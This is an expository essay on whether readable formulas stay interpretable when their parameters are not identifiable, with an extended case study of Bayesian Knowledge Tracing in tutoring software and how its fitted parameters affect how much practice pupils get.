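# Whether readable formulas give real interpretability when model parameters are not identifiable

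## Readable formulas and identifiable parameters

A readable formula is a model written as an equation or rule short enough for a person to inspect, with parameters whose names the person understands. Credit scores, drug-dosing models, epidemic forecasts and much tutoring software work this way. A parameter is a number that the equation leaves unspecified. To fit the model, a computer searches for the parameter values that bring the model's output closest to the recorded data. In a tutoring model, one parameter might be the "guess rate", the chance that a student who lacks a skill answers correctly anyway. People usually contrast readable formulas with black-box models, such as deep neural networks, which are too large or complicated for anyone to follow from input to output.

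A model's parameters are non-identifiable when many different settings fit the data equally well. The formula remains just as readable, but it can describe the same student, cell or borrower in several incompatible ways, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. Whether such a formula is still interpretable depends on what people want interpretability for.

### Why people want models they can read

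People tend to ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something that matters in use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of hiring, where an employer needs decisions that are legal and ethical as well as productive, but only productivity is easy to express as a number that a computer can maximise. Lipton also retells a medical case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. More test records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, but a doctor who saw a negative weight next to "asthma" might notice it.

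Oversight is another reason to want readable models. Courts use risk scores when they decide whom to detain, and accuracy figures offer little assurance that these scores treat racial groups fairly. European rules proposed at the time of Lipton's paper would let people contest automated decisions, which requires reasons that a person can check and, if they are false, overturn. Rudin (2018) goes furthest, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that readable models should replace explained black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Explanations added to a black box also have a similar identifiability problem, since, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, several distinct explanations can account equally well for the same inputs and outputs.

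"Interpretable" can refer to several properties, and Lipton's paper is the standard reference for distinguishing them. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with ten thousand plainly named weights is decomposable but too large for anyone to simulate, while a three-term formula over anonymous, heavily processed inputs is simulatable but not decomposable. Lipton also describes *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training procedure, for instance a proof that training will converge to a unique solution.

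Researchers still sort models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for short equations, as aiming at simulatability, because a person can inspect the resulting expression directly. Simulatability depends only on the expression, so a formula can qualify even when many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The answer to Lipton's question about a unique solution would then be no. Decomposability is harder to apply, because it requires a parameter to have a meaning but doesn't specify whether that meaning must be true. Lipton warns against accepting such meanings on trust. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

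### What it takes for data to fix a parameter

A model with a complete list of parameter values θ implies a probability distribution P_θ over observable data. The parameters are identifiable if and only if the map from θ to P_θ is one-to-one, meaning that different settings always imply different distributions. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, describe identifiability this way and also use a more flexible version for a single quantity of interest, q(θ), which is identifiable if any two settings that imply the same data distribution also give the same value of q. One parameter can therefore be identifiable when another in the same model is not.

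A simple example is y = a·b·x. Suppose x is a student's hours of practice, y is the gain in test score, and a psychologist has named a "attention" and b "efficiency". The formula becomes y = 6x whether (a, b) is (2, 3) or (6, 1). In general, multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Random noise in the scores does not change this, as long as the noise distribution does not depend on a or b separately.

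The data determine the product, a·b = 6, but not a and b individually. A function of parameters like this is called an identifiable combination. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, uses the same two pairs of numbers for a quantity that decays at rate p·q, and recommends rewriting such a model with a single parameter, κ = pq. Estimates of κ and their error bars are meaningful and can be compared across studies, unlike separate estimates of p and q.

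Readers can still learn quite a lot from the formula in the practice example, including the gain from ten hours of practice and the effect of doubling a student's attention, which raises the slope from 6 to 12 under both settings. They can't learn whether this student is attentive or what would happen if a coach brought attention to exactly 4. The slope would rise to 12 if the true setting were (2, 3) but fall to 4 if it were (6, 1). Because the data fit both settings equally well, they can't be used to determine whether the coaching would help or hurt.

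Unidentifiable parameters can have a few separate possible values instead of a continuous range. Alsammani describes a drug that moves between two compartments of the body while researchers measure only the outer one. Swapping the rate at which the drug leaves the body with the rate at which it returns from the outer compartment gives the same measured curve, to within about one part in ten trillion in his simulation. Exactly two sets of parameter values therefore fit the data (the parameters are "locally" but not "globally" identifiable), and outside knowledge that one process is faster would show which set is correct. In the a·b·x case, such knowledge can only narrow the range.

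### Structural failures, thin data and bad searches

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data of a given kind would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it closely enough to be useful. In the formula y = a·b·x, the parameters a and b are not structurally identifiable. A formula's parameters can also be structurally identifiable but poorly determined in practice, and biologists call extreme cases of this sloppy models.

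*Making a parameter structurally identifiable can do little to improve its estimate.* *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to estimate decision-making parameters from choices, has a parameter δ that becomes globally identifiable when a block of questions about risky options is included. At the study's sample sizes, with the number of questions matched, including the block narrowed the confidence interval by about 0.8% and did not change the typical error. Maclaren and Nicholson give a mathematical reason why an identifiable parameter can still be hard to estimate. If the map from parameters to data distributions is one-to-one, it has an inverse, but that inverse may be discontinuous, so that an arbitrarily small error in the distribution produces a large error in the parameter. They call a quantity "estimable" only if it avoids this problem.

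More data of the same kind helps with a practical failure, if the map is well behaved, but not with a structural one. The misfit for one observation depends on a and b only through their product, so the total misfit over n observations, which is a sum of n such terms, does too. With a hundred times as many students, the estimate of a·b will be about ten times as precise, but (2, 3) and (6, 1) will still fit equally well.

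Measuring a different quantity can help distinguish between tied settings. In Alsammani's epidemic example, a forecaster who sees only hospital admissions cannot learn how fast patients leave hospital, because discharges do not affect infections. Counting occupied beds helps, but counting admissions hourly instead of daily does not. A Bayesian analyst can also supply a prior distribution, which states which values seemed plausible beforehand. This will produce a definite answer for a and b, but the prior determines where that answer falls along the curve of tied settings.

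Identifiability also depends on what was happening while the data were collected. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) prove that a learning model's forgetting rates are recoverable, assuming a schedule with periods of rest and periods in which the learner practises one concept alone.

People often blame these problems on the fitting software, sometimes correctly. Fitting programs search step by step and can stop at a local optimum, a setting that is better than those near it but worse than some distant one. Gelman's blog post *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* includes an objection from the statistician Ben Goodrich. He notes that a user can miss a unique best answer because of bad starting values or too few iterations, and he doubts that many people would call that an identification problem. Gelman prefers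 to define identification in terms of the data in hand rather than an infinite supply, so usage varies.

Restarting the search from several places helps distinguish a poor search from non-identifiable parameters. When the runs end at different values, the search is at fault if their errors also differ, but a better search will not help if their errors are the same. For y = a·b·x with a true product of 6, ordinary gradient descent in small steps ends near (2.45, 2.45) when started from (1, 1), and near (5.04, 1.19) when started from (5, 1). Both runs fit perfectly, so the value each gives for "attention" depends mostly on where the run started.

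### Explaining the machine and explaining the world

A formula can explain how a machine reaches its output, or it can explain how the modelled student, cell or applicant works. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the first model audit and the second scientific inference, and complain that researchers conflate them. An auditor wants to know whether the model has bugs or breaks the law, while a scientist cares about the model only as a way to learn about the phenomenon being modelled. Scientific inference has traditionally depended on the strong condition that every variable, relation and parameter in the model represents something in the phenomenon.

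In their running example, a researcher predicts mathematics grades in Portuguese schools from grades in Portuguese and gets a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The data determine the slope reasonably well, and she can read it as the strength of an association. If she had written the slope as "reading skill" times "transfer to mathematics", every prediction would stay the same, and so would the result of an audit of those predictions. But the interval would then apply only to the product, and the data would not determine a value for either of the named factors.

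A model with identifiable parameters can still fail to describe how the world works. Tull and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, discuss a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. Because the model determines the bank's decisions, a correct account of it explains why an applicant was refused, but it may not explain why people default. An applicant might win approval by changing the number of pets on the form without becoming any more likely to repay. Even if unlimited data determined the weight on pets exactly, that weight would explain only the bank's decision.

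Non-identifiability therefore weakens the explanation of the world more than the explanation of the machine. A claim that this student is inattentive needs a value of a, which the data can't determine. The explanation of the machine is mostly unaffected, because a program that stores (2, 3) and one that stores (6, 1) both multiply three numbers, and anyone can check the multiplication.

The exception is software that acts on the undetermined number itself. Suppose tutoring software assigns extra drills whenever "attention" is below 5. A student fitted as (2, 3) gets the drills and the same student fitted as (6, 1) does not, although both fits predict identical scores. Every step is still visible, but if a parent asks why the software singled out their child, the explanation ends with where the fitting search started. Real tutoring systems can have this problem. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing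 (BKT) is a four-parameter model that infers from right and wrong answers whether a student has learned a skill. Whether the student has learned it is a latent variable, meaning that nobody ever observes it, and a tutor may use BKT's estimate of it to decide when practice stops.

### Two starting positions

Some researchers hold that a model's readability depends on its form and has little to do with its parameter values. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" only for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to existing scientific knowledge. They argue that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.0 in the usual units. Even with a badly wrong value of G, a physicist can see from the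 equation alone that closed orbits are possible. On this view, a formula with non-identifiable parameters is missing some scientific content, but its structure can still be inspected.

A short formula also helps people find parameters that are not identifiable. Anyone can notice that a and b appear only as a product, but nobody can check a network with a billion weights by eye. Software can help with less obvious cases in formulas. Alsammani's checks took under 0.2 seconds on each of six small models, although the method can fail on larger ones.

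Kostanian and Beklaryan write that "naming a parameter 'forgetting rate' does not make it one." The estimate may have nothing to do with forgetting if the observations don't determine it, and they object that researchers working on student models increasingly give such values scientific meaning without checking. Part of the worry is that the name misleads readers. A teacher who sees "forgetting rate: 0.3" on a screen will take it as a fact about a pupil, whereas a black box has no such label to misread.

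Much of the disagreement is about what gives a parameter its meaning. Gambhir and colleagues accept "strength of gravity" as the meaning of G because of its role in the equation, where force is proportional to it. In y = a·b·x, a and b play the same role, so that standard gives no way to decide which is "attention" and which is "efficiency". Newton's law has a similar ambiguity, since the orbit of a small moon determines only the product of G and the planet's mass. Physicists have never considered the law unreadable for that reason, though they did need a different kind of experiment to find the planet's mass.

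## Three student models with identical performance curves

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) has the same kind of ambiguity as y = a·b·x, which can affect how much work a child has to do. The model dates from the early 1990s, when Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, used it to decide which students in a programming course needed extra exercises. Much tutoring software still uses it. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, acknowledge that newer models predict answers better, but say BKT remains in use because it is interpretable and gives teachers estimates of mastery they can use.

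Researchers also read BKT's parameters as findings about learning. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that varied the colour and spacing of arithmetic problems and compared guess and slip rates across the conditions to find out which improved immediate performance and which improved long-term learning. Scientific inferences like these require parameter values that are true of the pupils.

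### The four parameters

BKT handles each skill separately. A skill might be dividing both sides of an equation by the same number. At any moment a pupil either knows the skill or doesn't, and in the standard version a pupil who has learned it never forgets it. Each skill has four probabilities:

- Initial knowledge, L₀: the chance that a pupil knows the skill before starting.
- Learning, T: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill learns it from one practice opportunity.
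- Guess, G: the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- Slip, S: the chance that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly.

Write L(j) for the chance that a pupil knows the skill after j practice opportunities, and C(j) for the chance that the pupil's next answer is correct. The model then consists of two equations:

L(j) = L(j − 1) + T·(1 − L(j − 1))

C(j) = (1 − S)·L(j) + G·(1 − L(j))

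The first equation adds the pupils who have just learned the skill to those who already knew it. The second adds correct guesses to the correct answers of pupils who know the skill and don't slip.

A tutor working with one child also has that child's answers and uses them to revise its estimate by Bayes' rule. If the current estimate is L, a correct answer changes it to L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G], and a wrong answer changes it to LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]. The tutor then applies the learning equation to account for the chance that the child learned from the question.

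Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, explain how this worked in their Cognitive Tutors, which about 150 American schools were then using for algebra and geometry courses. They fitted the four parameters for each skill in advance, from the records of a representative group of students. A pupil first did a small set of required problems in each section, then got more until the estimate for every skill in the section reached 0.95. In the programming tutor, a "skill meter" showed each estimate on screen as a shaded bar. Under the same rule, the 25 students in Corbett and Anderson's study received between 1 and 49 exercises beyond the 40 required, with an average of 23.

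### Three accounts of the same class

Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, made up three sets of parameters for a single skill:

| Setting | Initial knowledge (L₀) | Guess (G) | Learning (T) | Slip (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All three settings produce the same performance curve. About 53% of a class will answer the first question correctly, and the figure rises to about 70% after five practice opportunities and 80% after ten, then levels off near 95%.

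The settings differ in why the class does this well. In the Knowledge setting, 56% of pupils know the skill at the start and the others never answer correctly, so the share of correct first answers is 0.56 × 0.95 = 0.532. In the Reading Tutor setting, only 1% know the skill at the start, but pupils who don't know it answer correctly 53% of the time, so the share is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.53 = 0.534. After ten practice opportunities, 85% of the class knows the skill in the Knowledge setting, 78% in the Guess setting and 65% in the Reading Tutor setting.

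Beck and Chang based the guess rate of 0.53 on Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which used a speech recogniser to score children reading aloud. The recogniser often accepted misread words, and BKT can account for such errors only through the guess rate. The rate therefore mostly measured errors by the microphone and software rather than children's guessing. The 0.30 in the Guess setting was the highest value that the Cognitive Tutors' fitting code allowed.

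### Why the curves coincide

Beck and Chang showed that the curves match without explaining where the match comes from. van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, supplied the algebra, which takes only a few lines. By the learning equation, each practice opportunity multiplies the share of pupils who don't know the skill by (1 − T). After j opportunities that share is

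1 − L(j) = (1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j

The answer equation can also be written in terms of the pupils who don't know the skill, as C(j) = 1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L(j)). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

C(j) = 1 − S − A(1 − T)^j, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

The curve starts a distance A below its ceiling of 1 − S and closes a fraction T of the remaining gap with each practice opportunity. The model has four named parameters, but the curve depends on only three numbers, S, A and T. Initial knowledge and guessing affect the curve only through A, which is an identifiable combination like the product a·b.

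A is 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.418 for the Knowledge setting, 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.416 for the Guess setting, and 0.42 × 0.99 = 0.4158 for the Reading Tutor setting. The small differences come from rounding the parameters to two decimal places. With an initial knowledge of 0.562 in the Knowledge setting and 0.0095 in the Reading Tutor setting, A would be 0.416 in all three.

Infinitely many other settings give the same curve. With a slip rate of 0.05 and A at 0.416, the guess rate can be anything from 0 to about 0.53 if initial knowledge falls correspondingly from 0.56 to 0. The Cognitive Tutors' guess-rate cap of 0.30 rules out part of this range, including the Reading Tutor setting, but allows every setting between Knowledge and Guess.

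A researcher can therefore still read the slip rate and the learning rate from the class curve, compare the learning rates of two skills, and predict how many pupils will answer the tenth question correctly. The curve does not determine how much the class knew at the start, or therefore how much it knows at any later point before the ceiling. Beck and Chang concluded that even ten times as much data wouldn't help. This is correct for class averages, but van de Sande shows that the full sequence of each pupil's right and wrong answers does distinguish the three settings.

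### How much practice a pupil gets

The choice of setting matters because a tutor acts on L, which the class curve doesn't determine.

Suppose a school is deciding how much practice to schedule. Knowledge is above 95% after j practice opportunities when (1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j is below 0.05. With T at 0.1, that takes 21 opportunities in the Knowledge setting, 25 in the Guess setting and 29 in the Reading Tutor setting. (Beck and Chang print 24 for Knowledge and 32 for Reading Tutor, each three higher than the formula gives, so the gap is still eight.) Eight extra exercises per skill is a lot of work in a course with dozens of skills.

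A running tutor updates its estimate after every answer instead of waiting for a scheduled number of questions, and in this use the settings diverge further. For a child who answers everything correctly, the estimate in the Guess setting starts at 0.36. The first correct answer raises it to 0.342 / (0.342 + 0.192) = 0.64, and the learning step then raises it to 0.68. It reaches 0.88 after the second correct answer and 0.96 after the third, so the child has finished. In the Reading Tutor setting, where a correct answer is weak evidence, the same child needs eight correct answers in a row to finish. In the Knowledge setting, one is enough. The guess rate there is zero, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 1 however many mistakes came before it, and no later mistake can lower it.

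| Setting | Opportunities until expected knowledge passes 95% | Correct answers in a row until the tutor's estimate passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 21 | 1 |
| Guess | 25 | 3 |
| Reading Tutor | 29 | 8 |

Developers who match only the class curve have no reason to prefer the setting that requires eight correct answers over the one that requires three. Beck and Chang note that the search method in the fitting software determines which of the tied settings the software returns, and they call this "a rather odd dependency". The choice of setting also affects teaching, because the Reading Tutor displayed instruction whenever its estimate of a child's knowledge fell below a threshold.

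Researchers face a related difficulty when they pool many skills to plot how well a teaching method works for pupils with low, medium and high knowledge. If the software happens to return something like the Knowledge setting for some skills and something like the Guess setting for others, pupils with the same real knowledge will end up in different groups, and the differences between the groups will be harder to see.

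Models with different equations can also make similar predictions but lead to different amounts of practice. In *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies*, Rollinson and Brunskill fitted BKT and two competitors to records of 3,292 students learning algebra. One competitor predicts from the number of questions a student has seen, and the other counts successes and failures separately. The three models had similar typical prediction errors, between 0.353 and 0.374, where 1 is the worst possible. Rollinson and Brunskill then applied the same stopping rule to each model, ending practice once another question was unlikely to change the predicted chance of a correct answer by more than 0.01. For a skill that involved plotting points on a number line, the expected number of questions was 7.0 with BKT and 20.7 with the model that counts successes and failures. These numbers were calculated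 from a single dataset, and nobody tested which amount of practice taught students more.

LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment* describes a classroom experiment that measured how new parameter settings in a geometry tutor affected students. The researchers changed the settings for skills that students seemed to be over-practising, such as finding the area of a rectangle, where 18 rounds of practice had lowered the error rate only from 12% to 8%. High-school students with the new settings spent about 22 minutes (12%) less on the tutor than a control group, and the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly on an immediate test or on another two weeks later. The new settings weren't tied with the old ones in Beck and Chang's sense, so the experiment is evidence about how parameter values affect students' time, not about ties. The result suggests that some students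 had been practising skills that the tutor wrongly counted as unlearned.

Corbett and Anderson found in 1992 that good predictions of students' answers are weak evidence that the knowledge estimates are right. If the 0.95 rule worked perfectly, students who needed many exercises to reach 0.95 should have done as well on the final quiz as those who needed few. They did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between the number of exercises and the quiz score. Refitting the parameters afterwards raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy inside the tutor from 0.71 to 0.90. The final knowledge estimates still didn't reliably predict quiz scores, partly because the rule had pushed nearly all the estimates into a narrow band near 1. Corbett and Anderson also mention study habits and the different software used for the quiz, so the result can't be attributed to the parameters alone.

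### The Reading Tutor experiment

Beck and Chang's remedy was to give the fitting software information about which parameter values are plausible. They tried this on a year of Reading Tutor data from 2002–2003. The 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, used the program for an average of 8.5 hours each and read about 1.95 million words in total. Beck and Chang treated each of the 3,532 distinct words as a separate skill with its own four parameters, and randomly assigned the children to a training group or a test group.

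They fitted BKT twice. The baseline started the search for each word from the average parameter values in an earlier experiment. The other version used Dirichlet priors, which can be written as counts of imaginary observations. The prior for initial knowledge consisted of 9 imaginary cases of a child who knew the word and 6 of a child who didn't, for a mean of 0.6. The counts were 2 and 9 for learning, 19 and 9 for guessing, and 1 and 15 for slipping. Real observations add to these counts, so the estimates for a rare word stay close to the prior, while those for a word with hundreds of observations can move far from it. Multiplying all the counts by ten would keep the same means, but it would take much more data to move the estimates away from them.

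Beck and Chang chose the numbers partly from histograms of earlier parameter estimates and partly by judgement, because some of the estimates made no sense. For about 10% of words, the old learning rate implied that children mastered the word after seeing it once, and for another 10% it implied that they would never master it.

The priors gave only a tiny, though real, advantage in prediction. Beck and Chang measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Both versions reached 0.653 on the training children. On the test children, the version with priors scored 0.620 and the baseline 0.614, each with a margin of 0.002.

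The parameters for individual words, however, differed widely between the two versions. Beck and Chang picked three words with different amounts of training data and calculated how often a child would have to practise each one to master it. With priors, the estimates were 24 times for "bought", 16 for "Rome" and 15 for "twist". The baseline estimates were 302, 5,306 and 22,313. Such slow learning was common in the baseline, which gave 918 words, about a quarter of the total, a learning rate of 0.002 or lower. The version with priors gave no word a rate that low. Yet the average learning rate over all words was 0.11 in both versions, so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

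Beck and Chang fitted both versions to children's answer sequences, so identical class curves can't fully explain the baseline's odd values. A lack of data probably contributed, since most English words are rare and half of the children were in the test group. If so, the failure was at least partly one of practical identifiability, the kind of problem where a prior helps most.

### What the priors added

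The prior nearly guarantees the fall from 918 words to none, so the fall is less impressive than it sounds. Beck and Chang believed that children learn words at a modest rate, and they chose a prior that pulls the estimates toward such a rate. With its imaginary counts of 2 and 9, the estimated learning rate is roughly (2 + cases of learning) / (11 + opportunities to learn). Even if no child ever learned a word, the estimate couldn't fall to 0.002 until the data contained almost a thousand opportunities.

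Beck and Chang's check against word frequency is better evidence. Children are more likely to know common words already, so initial knowledge (L₀) should rise with a word's frequency in English text. Frequencies ranged from 7.1% of all text for "the" to 0.000085% for "shear", and they took logarithms before comparing them with L₀. Frequency explained 16% of the variation in L₀ with the priors, compared with 1% in the baseline.

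Beck and Chang didn't build this pattern into the model. They gave every word the same prior and didn't use word frequency to set it. The children's answers must have pulled the estimates for the rarest words down, rather than only raising those for common words, because the fitted line puts the rarest words at about 0.4, well below the prior mean of 0.6. The prior supplied a plausible range for the parameters, and within that range the data could show which words children already knew. In the baseline, implausible combinations of the four parameters had mostly hidden that information. Even so, 84% of the variation remains unexplained, and word frequency is only a rough guide to what a particular seven-year-old has read.

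Even with the priors, the tied settings fit the class curve equally well, so any preference among them comes from the priors. Beck and Chang accept this and conclude that performance data alone aren't enough, and that developers should take a student model's claims about knowledge with "a large grain of salt".

Beck and Chang also expect the objection that the counts in their prior have no objective basis. They reply that leaving the prior out means assuming every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which nobody who has taught a child to read would believe. The reply is fair, but the prior makes the knowledge estimate depend partly on the developers' opinion, and an opinion that suits one tutor can be wrong for another. The prior mean for guessing was 19/28, or 0.68, which made sense for a lenient speech recogniser but would be far too high for a pupil typing the solution to an equation.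 Beck and Chang say that researchers working on a geometry tutor would have to choose their own numbers. Later researchers have tried other priors, as well as hard limits on each parameter's value.

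## Fitted parameters that contradict their names

Beck and Chang's three settings predict the same class average but give different probabilities to individual pupils' sequences of answers. Van de Sande noticed that the guess rate affects the update after a correct answer differently from the update after a wrong one, so adjusting the other parameters cannot compensate for a changed guess rate in both. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) then showed, in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. They used an existing result about hidden Markov models, a class that includes BKT, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each observation depends only on the current state. They also described a different problem that other researchers had been confusing with non-identifiability and that unlimited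 data cannot fix.

### What a second answer adds

In the Knowledge setting nobody can guess, so every pupil who answered the first question correctly knows the skill, and 95% of these pupils will answer the second correctly. In the Guess setting, 64% of such pupils knew the skill when they answered the first question and 68% know it by the second, so about 74% answer the second correctly (0.95 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32). In the Reading Tutor setting, nearly all of these pupils were guessing on the first question. Only 12% know the skill by the second question, and 58% answer it correctly.

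| Setting | Second answer correct, after a correct first | Second answer correct, after a wrong first | Second answer correct, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Guess | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Reading Tutor | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The last column is the class curve, which shows none of the information in the other two. Out of 1,000 pupils, 505 would get both questions right in the Knowledge setting, 395 in the Guess setting and 309 in the Reading Tutor setting. Developers could decide between a tutor that stops after one correct answer and one that requires eight by counting how many pupils in their own logs got both questions right.

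This comparison takes the slip and learning rates as known. If all four parameters are unknown, two answers per pupil are too few, because the four possible answer patterns have only three independent frequencies. Three answers per pupil are enough. Pupils can be divided into those who know the skill at the second question and those who don't. Within each group the three answers are independent, because in BKT answers are related only through knowledge. The eight possible patterns have seven independent frequencies, and there are seven unknowns: the size of one group, and each group's accuracy on each question. Mixtures like this have a single solution, apart from which group is which, as long as the groups differ in accuracy on all three questions.

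Under the no-forgetting rule, pupils who know the skill at the second question still know it at the third, so they are the group whose accuracy stays the same. Their error rate is S. The other group's accuracy is G on the second question and rises by T(1 − S − G) on the third, which gives T. The group sizes then give L₀. The argument works only if some pupils, but not all, know the skill at the start, the learning rate is strictly between 0 and 1, and G + S is not exactly 1. If G + S were 1, a correct answer would be equally likely with or without the skill.

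The direct argument is useful because the general theory doesn't always apply. Liu and Culpepper (2025) point out in *Designing Learning Intervention Studies* that existing theorems for conventional hidden Markov models assume a person can get from any state to any other. Standard BKT breaks that assumption because it assumes that pupils never forget a skill they have learned.

Even if a model is identifiable, that only guarantees that unlimited data would determine its parameters. *How Does Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model Emergence of Knowledge about a Mechanical System?* (Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports a fit of BKT to 447 segments of a physics game played by 64 groups of high-school students. The estimates of initial knowledge and guessing were highly correlated, which is roughly what one would expect if short records made the two hard to separate, though the correlation alone doesn't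 prove it. The fitting method also matters. Least-squares fitting to class averages discards the information in pupils' sequences of answers, so van de Sande recommends maximum likelihood, which scores each set of parameter values by the probability it gives to those sequences.

### A slip rate for pupils who never slip

Doroudi and Brunskill use the term "semantic degeneracy" for the remaining problem, in which the best-fitting parameters are inconsistent with the ideas behind the model. A fitted slip rate of 0.6, for instance, would mean that pupils who know a skill usually answer incorrectly. Doroudi and Brunskill produced such values by fitting BKT to data generated from other models of learning.

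Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, report detailed numbers from a simulation of this kind. Their simulated pupils learn gradually. A pupil's chance of answering question i correctly is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γi))), where θ is the pupil's initial ability and γ is the gain from each question. Abilities varied around −2, and γ was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. A typical slow learner improves from about 12% correct on the first question to 27% on the twentieth, and a typical fast learner from 13% to 50%. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to 200 pupils with 20 answers each, and got these values:

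| Simulated pupils | Initial knowledge (L₀) | Learning (T) | Guess (G) | Slip (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners | 0.123 | 0.021 | 0.123 | 0.448 |
| Fast learners | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.435 |
| Half of each | 0.065 | 0.022 | 0.152 | 0.410 |

Nobody in this simulation slips, because the simulation has no state of knowing the skill. BKT has only two levels of accuracy, G and 1 − S, so the fit has to approximate a gentle slope with one step between them. It places the upper level at 55% to 59% correct, which makes the "slip rate" S 0.41 to 0.45.

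Sample size is not to blame. In the same paper, Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to 200 pupils who really did learn all at once, with guess and slip rates of 0.20, and recovered 0.209 and 0.203. (Half of those pupils had a learning rate of 0.05 and half had 0.3. The fitted rate was 0.096, which describes neither half.)

A unique best fit doesn't show that a parameter means what its name says. The pupils' answers determine the error rate in the state that pupils enter and never leave. Calling that number a "slip rate" adds the claim that the pupil knew what to do and made a careless mistake, which the fitting procedure never tests. The procedure finds the values that bring BKT closest to the data, and such values exist however the pupils actually learn. Data from more pupils would only make the estimate of 0.448 more precise.

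A tutor that uses these values will stop too early. Doroudi and Brunskill ran the mixed fit on new simulated pupils, stopping practice at the usual threshold of a 0.95 probability that the pupil was in the upper state. When practice stopped, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, and fast learners 60%. Fitting BKT separately to each group lowered the figures to 45% and 56%. Pupils met the threshold despite these low figures because the fitted upper state represented limited skill.

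A tutor based on the gradual model brought both groups to about 96%, but these pupils learned gradually, as the model assumes. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried it on slow pupils who learned all at once, it gave an average of 19.4 unnecessary exercises, compared with 5.0 for BKT. Neither model is a safe default if nobody knows how the pupils learn.

### When a wrong answer raises the estimate

Some parameter values are worse than misnamed because they make the tutor update its estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose S and G are both 0.6, T is 0.1, and the current estimate of a pupil's knowledge is 0.50. After the learning step, a correct answer lowers the estimate to 0.46, and a wrong answer raises it to 0.64. If the pupil keeps answering wrongly, the estimate will eventually reach 0.95 and the pupil will finish.

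The condition G + S < 1 prevents this. It means that pupils who know the skill answer correctly more often than those who don't. A fit can violate it when accuracy falls over time, perhaps because later questions are harder. In BKT, pupils can enter the "knowing" state but never leave it, so if they end up doing worse, the fit will assign the lower accuracy to knowing.

van de Sande showed that this condition is too weak. After a run of wrong answers the estimate settles at

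(1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

This floor is above zero because a pupil may have learned from the question just missed. In the Guess setting it is 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.65, or about 0.11. The floor has to stay below 1, which requires

T < 1 − S / (1 − G)

Suppose the guess rate G is 0.3, the slip rate S is 0.4 and the learning rate T is 0.5. The guess and slip rates look tolerable and add up to 0.7, but T exceeds its bound of 0.43. If a pupil's estimated probability of mastery starts at 0.50, it will pass 0.95 after nine wrong answers in a row, because the learning assumed after each question outweighs the evidence from each wrong answer.

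### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to cap the guess and slip rates at 0.5, a rule that van de Sande attributes to Baker, Corbett and Aleven. If both rates are below 0.5, G + S is below 1. The cap doesn't enforce the bound on T, as the pupil with nine wrong answers shows. It also doesn't rule out any of the slip rates fitted to gradual learners, and it can exclude a sensible value, such as Beck and Chang's guess rate of 0.53 for a lenient speech recogniser.

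Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, start from what a teacher would expect of the estimate. Correct answers should never lower it and wrong answers should never raise it, even after the learning step. They derive G + S ≤ 1 and a new condition, that initial knowledge must be above the floor:

L₀ > (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

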